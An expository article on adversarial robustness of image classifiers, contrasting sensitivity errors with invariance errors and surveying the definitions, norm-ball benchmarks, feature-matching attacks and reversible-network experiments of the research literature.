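# Invariance-based adversarial examples and excessive invariance in classifiers

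## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the norm ball

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. A classifier is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the input has changed enough for a different label to be correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 20 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 3 from a standard dataset were altered so that people read it as a 5. Excessively invariant classifiers label both images as 3.

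Such a classifier may still meet the usual standard of robustness, which requires its output to stay constant within a set distance of an input. The 5 lies within the distance of the 3 that researchers commonly test, so a classifier that meets the standard at this particular 3 must mislabel the 5. The fault that the standard was meant to fix and the way it measures distance help explain why it requires this mistake.

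### From pixels to a label

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the notation that much of the field uses. An image enters the network as a list of pixel intensities, each scaled between 0 and 1. The network's layers transform this list into one score per class, called a logit. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. If the logits for "3", "5" and "8" are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "3".

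Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary is where the two highest logits tie. People also divide the space, with their own boundaries and a very large region of images that are not digits. The literature calls the source of correct labels the oracle, which in experiments is a panel of people. The classifier errs on any image that it labels differently from the oracle.

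### The familiar adversarial example

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong class and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output that class. For every network and every sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of ordinary photographs, faint changes made the network classify every picture as an ostrich. The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, on which the network gives the wrong output.

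Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.1. If every pixel moves by 0.1, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, each adds about 0.01 to the score, for a total of 7.84. The total is large because all the changes push the score in the same direction. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the network's loss (a number that grows as the output gets worse) responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. A shift of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that Google's image classifier GoogLeNet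 gave to a photograph.

In all these cases, the classifier's output changes even though the oracle's label does not. The classifier is too sensitive, and the obvious remedy is to make its output constant in a neighbourhood of each image.

### How to measure a change

A neighbourhood needs a distance. Carlini and Wagner list three that researchers commonly use, all from one family. For a change v with entries v₁ to vₙ, the ℓp norm is

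$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 2, this is Euclidean distance. As p grows without limit, the largest entry dominates, so ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ0 measure counts the pixels that have changed, however much each changed. Strictly, it is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.

Take an image of four grey pixels with intensities 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1. Raise the second by 0.3 and lower the third by 0.4, so that the image becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Two pixels have changed, so the ℓ0 size is 2. The ℓ2 size is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.5, and the ℓ∞ size is 0.4. Two other changes have the same ℓ2 size and look quite different under the other measures:

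| Change to the four-pixel image | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.3, another by 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One pixel by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four pixels by 0.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The norm ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose distance from it is at most ε. Of these changes to the four-pixel image, only the last stays within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, and only the middle one stays within an ℓ0 ball of radius 1. The choice of norm therefore determines which changes count as small. An ℓ∞ ball with a small radius can also contain images that are far away in Euclidean distance. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, about as far as switching 70 pixels from fully off to fully on.

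None of these measures takes into account which digit or animal an image shows. Carlini and Wagner conceded that no distance metric matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, and used these three because earlier attacks and defences had used them.

### Robust error, and what researchers do with it

With a ball in hand one can write down a target. Let f be the classifier, (x, y) an image and its label drawn from the data distribution D, and Δ a change to the image. Tramèr and colleagues state the robust error as

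$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\Delta)\neq y\}\right].$$

The bracket equals 1 if any change of size at most ε makes the classifier output something other than y, and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages this over the data. If such a change exists for 13 images in 100, the robust error is 13% and the robust accuracy is 87%. An unaltered image that the classifier gets wrong also counts as an error, since Δ may be zero.

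Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. For *RobustBench*, their public ranking of robust image classifiers, they instead run a fixed set of four attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might find a change that these four missed. The gap can be very large. Defensive distillation, for example, cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner later wrote attacks that succeeded against it every time.

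Adversarial training puts the worst case into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form. They replaced the yes-or-no count in the formula with a smooth loss L and looked for network parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\Delta, y)\right].$$

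The inner problem is an attack, which they carried out by projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a random point in the ball, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back to the edge of the ball if the step took it outside, and repeats. For handwritten digits they took 40 steps of 0.01 in a ball of radius 0.3. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that the altered image replaces the original, still paired with the label y. Their digit classifier scored 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran on it directly.

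Certification proves that no change within the norm ball alters the classifier's label, whereas an attack only searches for such a change. A linear classifier with two classes decides by the sign of a weighted sum, and a change within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε can move that sum by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example with 784 weights of 0.1 and a radius of 0.1, the limit is 7.84, so any image whose score is further than that from zero has a guaranteed label. For deep networks, the usual approach is to compute, layer by layer, a range that each internal value cannot leave anywhere in the ball. If the lower bound on the logit for y exceeds the upper bound on every other logit, the image is certified. The computed ranges are wider than the true ones, so the share of certified images is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and often a poor one unless the network was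 trained for certification from the start. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier with 87% certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 0.4, which means that for 87% of test images, the classifier provably outputs the test label for every version of the image in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.4.

### The original label

Every version of the formula compares the output on x + Δ with y, the label of x, without checking the oracle's label for x + Δ. This is harmless if the ball is label-preserving, meaning that no change within it alters the oracle's label. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that it is in 2013, when they wrote that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Goodfellow and colleagues were more explicit, observing that adversarial training replaces a human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

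If the ball around a 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, the formula counts an output of 5 as an error and an output of 3 as a success. Adversarial training makes this worse, because its inner search looks for images in the ball where the network's output departs from 3. If the network has begun to recognise the 5, the search will return that image as a training example labelled 3. A certificate that the output is 3 throughout the ball also covers this image. The proof can be correct and still guarantee the wrong label, because it concerns only what the network outputs.

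The assumption that every image in the ball keeps its label clearly fails at a large enough radius. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. That grey image is therefore in the ball around every image in the dataset. Whatever class the classifier gives it, the formula counts a failure for every test image of every other class, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10%. They were criticizing an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, evidently because its attack was too weak to find the grey image. This argument doesn't apply at smaller radii, where whether a ball preserves labels depends on how people perceive the images, which the formula doesn't measure.

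### Three datasets and their usual radii

Most of the evidence comes from three image datasets. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. The usual ℓ∞ radius is 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used, though some defences go up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues also tested ℓ0 changes of 25 pixels and a model trained at an ℓ2 radius of 2. These radii are large because nearly all MNIST pixels are black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that each pixel in effect records "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate large shifts in grey level, and they found that people could easily read the shifted digits.

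CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for this dataset. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 steps. This is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a tenth of the MNIST radius. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. Croce and colleagues say that the field chose its radii so that the true label should stay the same, which makes the assumption of label preservation a rule for choosing ε.

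Robustness has been much harder to achieve on photographs, even at these smaller radii. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under attack in 2017, and the best entry in the RobustBench ranking in 2021 reached 66.56%. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST for their experiments because it was the only vision dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers that were strongly robust in large balls. If such robustness produces excessive invariance, one would expect it to appear first on MNIST.

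### How the opposite fault came into view

The first step came from a variation on the familiar attack. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) altered an image imperceptibly until its activations inside the network resembled those of a natural image from another class, rather than aiming for a wrong label. The attack is also known as feature adversaries. They presented the result as a new kind of adversarial image, but it also means that the network represents the altered image and the one it imitates in nearly the same way, although anyone can see that they show different things.

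Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named this interpretation in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an ImageNet classifier that they could run backwards, and used it to make images with quite different content but exactly the same 1,000 logits. They didn't limit the size of the change, so the result did not yet apply to the norm ball or the defences built on it.

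A year later, two of the same researchers worked with specialists in attacks on neural networks to look for label-changing alterations to MNIST images inside the ball (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*). They had people judge the results, and reported that classifiers trained for robustness in the ball could be more vulnerable to these alterations than classifiers with no defence. The 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, which includes the 3 that becomes a 5, is the fuller version of that work. It adds images that one of the researchers altered by hand, and it also attacks a classifier that came with a certificate.

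## What counts as an invariance error, and how it mirrors a sensitivity error

A good classifier ignores most changes to an image. A handwritten 3 is still a 3 after someone shifts it by two pixels or thickens its strokes, and the classifier should still label it "3". Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) call a change a nuisance if the oracle's label stays the same, and semantic if the label changes. Invariance to nuisance changes is desirable, but invariance becomes excessive when it extends to semantic changes.

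A definition of this must specify which part of the classifier's computation has to stay the same, how much the input may change, and how to treat images that no longer show any digit. Researchers have made different choices on these points.

### The definitions side by side

Tramèr and colleagues begin with the broadest definition in use. For a classifier f and an oracle O, an adversarial example is any input x′ crafted so that f(x′) ≠ O(x′). This definition involves no starting image or distance, so it covers every error an attacker can cause, but it is hard to work with because the oracle must label each new candidate.

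The 2018 definition by Jacobsen and colleagues adds a starting image x. Let G be the output of one of the network's layers, its logits, or its final decision. The pre-image of x under G is the set of all inputs for which G has the same value as it has for x. An invariance example is an input in that set to which the oracle gives a different label:

$$G(x')=G(x),\qquad O(x')\neq O(x).$$

The choice of G matters because the pre-images are nested. A network computes its layers in order, so two inputs that agree at one layer agree at every later one. The pre-image of a layer therefore lies inside that of the logits, which lies inside that of the decision. (The printed paper has the second inclusion sign reversed.) Agreement at a later stage doesn't imply agreement at an earlier one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same decision as logits of 9, 4 and 1. Agreement at an early layer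 is the most damaging, since no later layer can distinguish the two inputs. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, found such agreement in the first layer of a small digit network. They changed a 3 into a 6 and into a 4 without changing the value of any of that layer's 100 units.

The 2020 definition by Tramèr and colleagues looks only at the final decision, and adds three conditions. The classifier must be right about the starting image, the altered image must have a valid label, and the change must be small:

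$$f(x')=f(x)=O(x),\qquad O(x')\notin\{O(x),\bot\},\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The symbol ⊥ is the oracle's answer for an input with no valid label. Excluding such inputs keeps a uniform grey square from counting as an invariance example of a 3. The classifier must also label the starting image correctly. Otherwise, if it mistook a 3 for a 5, every correctly classified 5 would count as an invariance example of that 3.

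The 2020 definition of a sensitivity example requires a correctly classified input, a change of size at most ε, and a different output. It assumes that O(x′) = O(x) but does not require it. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues makes this equality part of the definition. If a classifier correctly answers "5" for the 3 that becomes a 5, this is a sensitivity example under the 2020 definition but not a mistake under the 2019 one. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) is stricter still. Under its definition, a change that alters the true label cannot be adversarial at all. It also excludes inputs outside the labelled domain, because the classifier is not required to label them.

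With the oracle's label checked, the possible outcomes for an altered version of a correctly classified 3 are these:

| People read the altered image as | Classifier outputs 3 | Classifier outputs 5 | Classifier outputs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | correct | sensitivity example | sensitivity example |
| 5 | invariance example | correct | wrong, but neither type |
| no digit | no right answer | no right answer | no right answer |

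The usual robust error looks only at the columns.

### One wrong answer, two starting points

Take an image that people read as a 5 and the classifier labels 3. Someone who made it from a correctly classified 3 has changed the oracle's label but not the output, so it is an invariance example. Someone who made the same image from a correctly classified 5 has changed the output but not the label, so it is a sensitivity example. In symbols, with x₁ as the 5 and x₂ as the 3,

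$$f(x')\neq f(x_1),\quad O(x')=O(x_1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x')=f(x_2),\quad O(x')\neq O(x_2).$$

Jacobsen and colleagues call this change of reference the key difference between the two failures. It also explains the odd cell in the table. An image that people read as a 5 and the classifier labels 8 is a sensitivity example relative to a 5 and an invariance example relative to an 8. If any size of change is allowed, every error on a validly labelled input is of both types, provided that the classifier gets at least one input right in each of the two classes. The names then describe two ways of searching for errors. A sensitivity attack tries to change the classifier's output while keeping the true label fixed, and an invariance attack does the reverse.

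The same puzzle arises in the ordinary literature on robustness. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, ask whether a misclassified test image with a correctly classified neighbour counts as an adversarial example for that neighbour. They acknowledge the ambiguity and keep the usual definition, which starts only from correctly classified images.

A limit on the size of the change breaks the symmetry, because the image may be close to one starting point and far from the other. Tramèr and colleagues had a more practical reason for adding one. If only the final decision has to stay the same, an attacker with no limit could start from an 8 and submit an unaltered image of any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. A classifier with 99% accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images would allow about a hundred such "attacks", which would reveal only its ordinary test error. This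 objection is much weaker against the 2018 definition when G is the logits. An ordinary misclassified photograph has the wrong largest logit, but it is very unlikely to match another photograph in all 1,000 logits.

The size limit also settles when invariance errors can occur inside the ball at all. Tramèr and colleagues define the distance from x to the nearest input with a different valid label:

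$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{O(x),\bot\}\}.$$

The ball of radius ε around x contains no invariance examples if ε is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. If ε is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, any classifier that labels x correctly and assigns the same label throughout the ball has an invariance example there. The argument for a trade-off between the two errors builds on $\varepsilon^*(x)$.

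### A constant classifier and two spheres

A classifier that outputs "3" for every input has no sensitivity examples at any radius. Its decision pre-image is the entire input space, so any image of another digit within the radius of a 3 is an invariance example of that 3. If the ten digits are equally common, its accuracy on unaltered images and its robust accuracy at every radius are both 10%. No classifier can achieve higher robust accuracy once the ℓ∞ radius exceeds 0.5. Jacobsen and colleagues used this case in 2019 to argue that researchers should track accuracy, sensitivity and invariance together, instead of considering only the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

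The constant classifier's failure already shows up in ordinary accuracy, so that case proves little by itself. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) provides a harder case. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500-dimensional space, and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The oracle is a formula, the distance from the centre, so nobody can dispute a label. Moving a point around its sphere is a nuisance change, and moving it to the other sphere is a semantic change. The shortest semantic change is a move of 0.3 along the radius.

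Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose decision depends on a weighted sum of squared coordinates. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points, although more than 300 of its weights were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the effects of weights that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can choose a point where they don't.

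Jacobsen and colleagues reduced this to a classifier simple enough to check by hand. It computes a point's length from the first 490 coordinates, ignoring the last ten, and compares the result with a threshold. The ignored coordinates account for about 2% of a random point's squared length, so the computed length is about 0.99 for inner points and 1.29 for outer ones, and accuracy is close to 100%. The researchers fitted the threshold to training data, but a value of 1.15, halfway between the two radii, keeps the arithmetic simple here.

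An inner point whose ignored coordinates are all zero has a measured length of 1. Moving it by t in the ignored coordinates gives it a true length of √(1 + t²), which reaches 1.3 when t = √0.69, or about 0.83. This move produces an invariance example of that size, because the point is now on the outer sphere but its measured length is still 1, so the classifier still outputs "inner".

An outer point whose ignored coordinates are all zero has a measured length of 1.3. If it slides along the outer sphere until its measured length falls to 1.15, the ignored coordinates must have a combined length of √(1.69 − 1.3225), or about 0.61, to keep the true length at 1.3. The point has then moved √(0.15² + 0.61²), or about 0.62. If it slides any further, the output flips to "inner" even though the point is still on the outer sphere, which makes it a sensitivity example.

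Neither attack works from the other sphere. A point that slides along the inner sphere always has a measured length of at most 1, so its output never changes. No point on the inner sphere has a measured length above 1.15, so an outer point cannot move there and keep its output. Someone who tested only for sensitivity, on a sample drawn mostly from the inner sphere, would find almost no errors.

Here too, the type of error depends on the starting point. The invariance example of size 0.83 lies on the outer sphere, but the classifier labels it "inner". It is √(0.3² + 0.69), or about 0.88, from the outer starting point, and relative to that point it is a sensitivity example. With a bound of 0.85, it would count only as an invariance example for these two starting points.

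### What a linear map shows

The spheres classifier fails because it gives some directions no weight. A linear map makes it easy to separate this from giving a direction too much weight. Suppose that a network's computation is multiplication by a matrix A, so that a change v in the input changes the output by Av. The singular values of A are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. Take

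$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are 10 and 0.01. A change of 0.1 in the first input moves the output by 1. To move it as far through the second input takes a change of 100. The largest singular value limits how much the output can respond to a small change, which is the concern with sensitivity. The smallest singular value limits how little it can respond to a large change, which is the concern with invariance. Training that cuts 10 down to 1 repairs the first weakness and leaves 0.01 where it was. If the smallest value is exactly zero, some changes have no effect at all; the set of such changes is the null space of A.

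Behrmann and colleagues describe the two failures as dual. Large singular values make the map from input to output unstable, while small ones make the inverse map unstable, because a tiny difference in output can correspond to an enormous difference in input. Their example digits, a 3, a 6 and a 4, fit this description. A layer that takes 100 weighted sums of 784 pixels has a null space of at least 684 dimensions, and some directions in it evidently matter to people. The layer then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and so discards more information. Functions that keep a slight slope below zero avoid this exact loss, but Behrmann and colleagues point out that the response there is still very weak and the inverse unstable.

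Singular values don't show whether a direction matters to the oracle, and a weak response to a nuisance is desirable. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) specifies which direction matters by using a linear model where the true label depends on only one. Changes perpendicular to that direction preserve the label exactly, and the model's adversarial sensitivity is the largest output change that one of them can cause. The matching invariance fault would be a weak response along the true direction, and a predictor can have either fault without the other.

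### Scoring against the right label

Learning theorists reached the same issue by asking what a classifier's output on an altered input should be compared with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three answers in the literature. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, studied two of them under other names, which *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) matches up:

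| The output on the altered input should equal | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| the output on the original | prediction change | none |
| the true label of the original | corrupted instance | constant in the ball |
| the true label of the altered input | error region | exact in the ball |

Writing B(x) for the ball around x, the last two risks are

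$$R^{C}=\Pr_x\big[\exists z\in B(x): f(z)\neq O(x)\big],\qquad R^{E}=\Pr_x\big[\exists z\in B(x): f(z)\neq O(z)\big].$$

The robust error that image researchers report is the constant-in-the-ball risk. The exact-in-the-ball risk counts both invariance and sensitivity errors. Diochnos and colleagues note that all three risks are equal if the classifier labels the original inputs correctly and nearby inputs always share a true label. They call the second condition "truth proximity", which is the same as assuming a label-preserving ball.

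Where that assumption fails, the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risks can differ completely. Let the inputs be strings of bits, and let the label say whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 as soon as the attacker may flip a single bit, although its exact-in-the-ball risk is always 0. On uniformly random strings, a rule that always gives the same answer has a constant-in-the-ball risk of only 1/2, which is better than the true rule's. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds that as the ball grows to cover the whole space, a constant function minimizes this risk.

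A milder case is closer to what happens in practice. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when five particular bits are all 1, and a program has learned a stricter rule that also requires fifteen other bits to be 1. On random strings the learned rule is right about 97% of the time, because both rules nearly always give "no". Changing its output takes ten flips on average, so it looks robust. Yet flipping only the zeros among the five bits that matter, 2.5 of them on average, makes "yes" the right answer, while the learned rule almost always still gives "no". Diochnos and colleagues proved that, for rules of this kind, robustness measured by prediction change is about half the number of bits in the learned rule, however few bits the true rule uses, whereas robustness measured by the error region depends on whichever rule uses fewer bits.

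They and Gourdeau and colleagues both prefer the exact definition on these grounds. In practice, however, nobody can compute it from a labelled dataset, because it needs true labels for inputs outside the dataset. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which no amount of data helps. The first two bits of every string in the data are equal, and the true label is a copy of one of them. Suppose a learner outputs the first bit, but the true label is the second. Flipping the first bit changes the output but not the label, and flipping the second changes the label but not the output. If a coin toss decides which bit is the true label, any learner has an expected risk of at least 1/2. Gourdeau and colleagues also prove that, without assumptions about how the data are distributed, only trivial classes of rules can be learned robustly in this sense from random examples, even if an attacker can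 flip only one bit. A learner that can also ask the oracle about inputs it chooses avoids some of these limits.

### Can people serve as an oracle?

For images, the oracle's labels come from people, who can be unsure, disagree, or answer differently in different circumstances. If the correct label is unclear, it is also unclear whether it has changed, so one might doubt that invariance errors are well defined.

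The same doubt applies to sensitivity errors, because saying that a label has *not* changed is also a claim about the oracle. It gets less attention there because the changes are usually too faint to see. Invariance errors still occur in the spheres task, where the oracle is exact, so the concept doesn't depend on human judgement. The doubt is about measuring the errors, and how much it matters depends on the images.

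In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues measured how often an attack on MNIST digits changed the label that people gave them. For 98 of 100 unaltered digits, everyone who saw the digit labelled it correctly, and for the other two, over 90% did. The same panel of 40 then judged 100 digits that an attack had altered in about 25 pixels each. At least 70% of those who saw the digit agreed on a new label for 48 digits and on the original label for 34. The other 18 had no consensus, so the label changed for 48% to 66% of the digits, depending on how one counts those 18. Tramèr and colleagues adopted the 70% threshold as their working oracle. The threshold is a convention, and a stricter one would find fewer invariance examples, but it is the same for every classifier, so comparisons between classifiers are safer than the absolute rates.

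The circumstances in which a person judges an image are harder to fix by convention. Diochnos and colleagues mention images made to fool people who have little time to look, for which "I do not know" is a plausible answer. With more time, the same person might well give a label. The answer can depend as much on the question asked as on the time allowed. Jacobsen and colleagues show a photograph in which a strawberry has replaced a tennis ball, and concede that the case is ambiguous because the picture contains two objects.

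Another way to handle disagreement is to treat it as part of the ground truth. If 60% of people read a digit as a 4 and 40% as a 9, the oracle's answer can be that split, and a nuisance change is one that preserves it. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) applies this idea to linear classifiers. It defines an attack as consistent if it preserves the true score behind the label, and therefore the probability of each label. This is stricter than preserving the most likely label, so counting only consistent attacks gives a lower bound on a classifier's vulnerability to label-preserving changes. The standard robust error, which also counts changes that alter the label, gives an upper bound.

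## Giving one image the internal representation of another

Feature matching gives one image nearly the same activations (the values a layer's units compute) as an image of something else. The later layers then have little information to distinguish the two.

### Matching a hidden layer

Sabour and colleagues start with two photographs of different classes, a source $I_s$ and a guide $I_g$, and choose a layer k of a trained network. Writing $\phi_k(I)$ for the activations of image I at that layer, they look for

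$$I_\alpha=\arg\min_I \|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|I-I_s\|_\infty<\delta.$$

Passing the guide through the network once gives the target activations. The search then adjusts the source's pixels step by step, much like the attack used in adversarial training, except that it lowers the distance to the target activations instead of raising the loss. Each colour value stays within δ of its original value, and the network's weights stay fixed. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this as a reworking of the attack by Szegedy and colleagues, with a hidden layer as the target instead of the output.

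The usual δ was 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, two and a half times the radius now standard for ImageNet. At that size, the researchers saw almost no distortion and no trace of the guide in the altered image. They worked mainly with Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, and matched representations at several layers, from the second convolutional layer to FC7, the last layer before the class scores.

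The formula doesn't include labels, but the labels the networks assign change anyway. For 100 random pairs matched at FC7, Caffenet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases. Other networks, trained on ImageNet or on a collection of scenes, gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. Images made for one network also fooled the others about 54% of the time, but usually into a label other than the guide's, so the match itself is mostly specific to one network.

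Under the definitions in the previous section, the altered image is a sensitivity example relative to the source. Relative to the guide, it is nearly an invariance example at layer k, because the two images have nearly the same activations there but people see different objects in them. The bound δ limits only the distance from the source, so the guide can be any distance away.

### How close the match is

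Even a loose match could produce the guide's label, so Sabour and colleagues also measured how much of the original distance between source and guide remained after the search. A value of 0 would mean identical activations, and 1 would mean no progress. They ran the same search on a copy of Caffenet with random weights:

| Caffenet layer | Weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
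| Second convolutional layer | trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Second convolutional layer | random, orthogonal | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| FC7 | trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FC7 | random, orthogonal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

At FC7, the usual δ removes 88% of the distance, but near the input about two thirds of it remains. Similarly, images reconstructed from low-layer activations look more like the source, while those reconstructed from high-layer activations look like the guide.

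Whether 12% is close depends on how far apart natural images are. At FC7, the altered image was often nearer to the guide than any training image was. For 71% of pairs in Caffenet and 87% in GoogLeNet, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class. The researchers also fitted a Gaussian distribution to some of the guide's neighbours and found that the altered image's activations were about as probable under it as those of other nearby natural images. Images made by the older, label-changing attack had less probable activations, so monitoring FC7 for unusual activations would be more likely to catch that attack.

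Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, in which many small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output, does not account for this result. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search, at least 80% of the distance between the two images' internal representations remained.

The method also failed on some images, mostly low-resolution images and handwritten characters. It worked for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images on LeNet, a small digit network. For others, the researchers had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. It is then unclear whether the altered image keeps the source's label, and large norm balls on MNIST have the same problem.

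### An exact match by inversion

A search of this kind leaves some distance between the two representations, so a critic can always argue that the remaining difference matters. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by building a classifier that loses no information about the image until its last step. They called their method metameric sampling, after metamers, which are physically different lights that people see as the same colour.

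The basic block of a reversible network splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs a and b + g(a), where g can be any network. Because the output includes a, we can recompute g(a) and subtract it to recover b. Stacking these blocks, with the halves swapping roles between them, gives a deep network that can run in both directions. Its output has as many numbers as its input, which is 150,528 for a 224×224 colour image.

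The classifier uses 1,000 of these numbers as its logits, which the paper calls $z_s$. It ignores the other 149,528, called $z_n$. Let F be the whole network, and take two photographs $x_1$ and $x_2$. The new image is

$$x'=F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\,z_n(x_2)\big).$$

Running x′ forwards returns the logits of $x_1$, all 1,000 of them, with no search and no error beyond rounding.

A toy network that takes a two-pixel image $(a, b)$ shows the steps. Its outputs are $z_n=a$ and the score $z_s=b+a^2$. The image (0.2, 0.9) has a score of 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.94, and the image (0.8, 0.1) has a score of 0.1 + 0.64 = 0.74. Giving the second image the first one's score while keeping a = 0.8 requires b = 0.94 − 0.64 = 0.30. The resulting image, (0.8, 0.3), has the same score as the first image but is much closer to the second.

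Mixed photographs also looked like the photograph that supplied $z_n$, while the classifier assigned them exactly the same probabilities as the photograph that supplied $z_s$. Jacobsen and colleagues could replace the content of almost any image this way, in both MNIST and ImageNet. So the 1,000 logits, which are all the classifier uses, contain very little of what a person sees in the picture.

This result does not seem to be peculiar to reversible networks or to weak ones. The reversible classifier's top-1 error on ImageNet (the share of images for which its first choice was wrong) was 29.5%, a little worse than the 24.7% of ResNet-50, a standard network. Jacobsen and colleagues also tested ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50 that is not reversible. They used a gradient search like that of Sabour and colleagues, matching the logits and putting no limit on the change to the pixels.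 The logits agreed only approximately, but the images again showed different content.

### Where the collisions come from

Some collisions are unavoidable with any training method, because a smooth map from 150,528 numbers to 1,000 has at least 149,528 dimensions around a typical image along which the output stays the same.

Ordinary networks also lose information through operations other than ReLU. A pooling layer that keeps the largest of four neighbouring values discards the other three and the position of the one it kept. Caffenet reduces an input of 154,587 numbers to 64,896 at the third convolutional layer, 9,216 at the fifth pooling layer and 4,096 at FC7.

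Sabour and colleagues concluded, however, that there is no simple relation between a layer's size and how close a match the search can reach. Caffenet's second convolutional layer, for example, has 186,624 values, more than the input, yet the search still removed over half the distance there at δ = 25.

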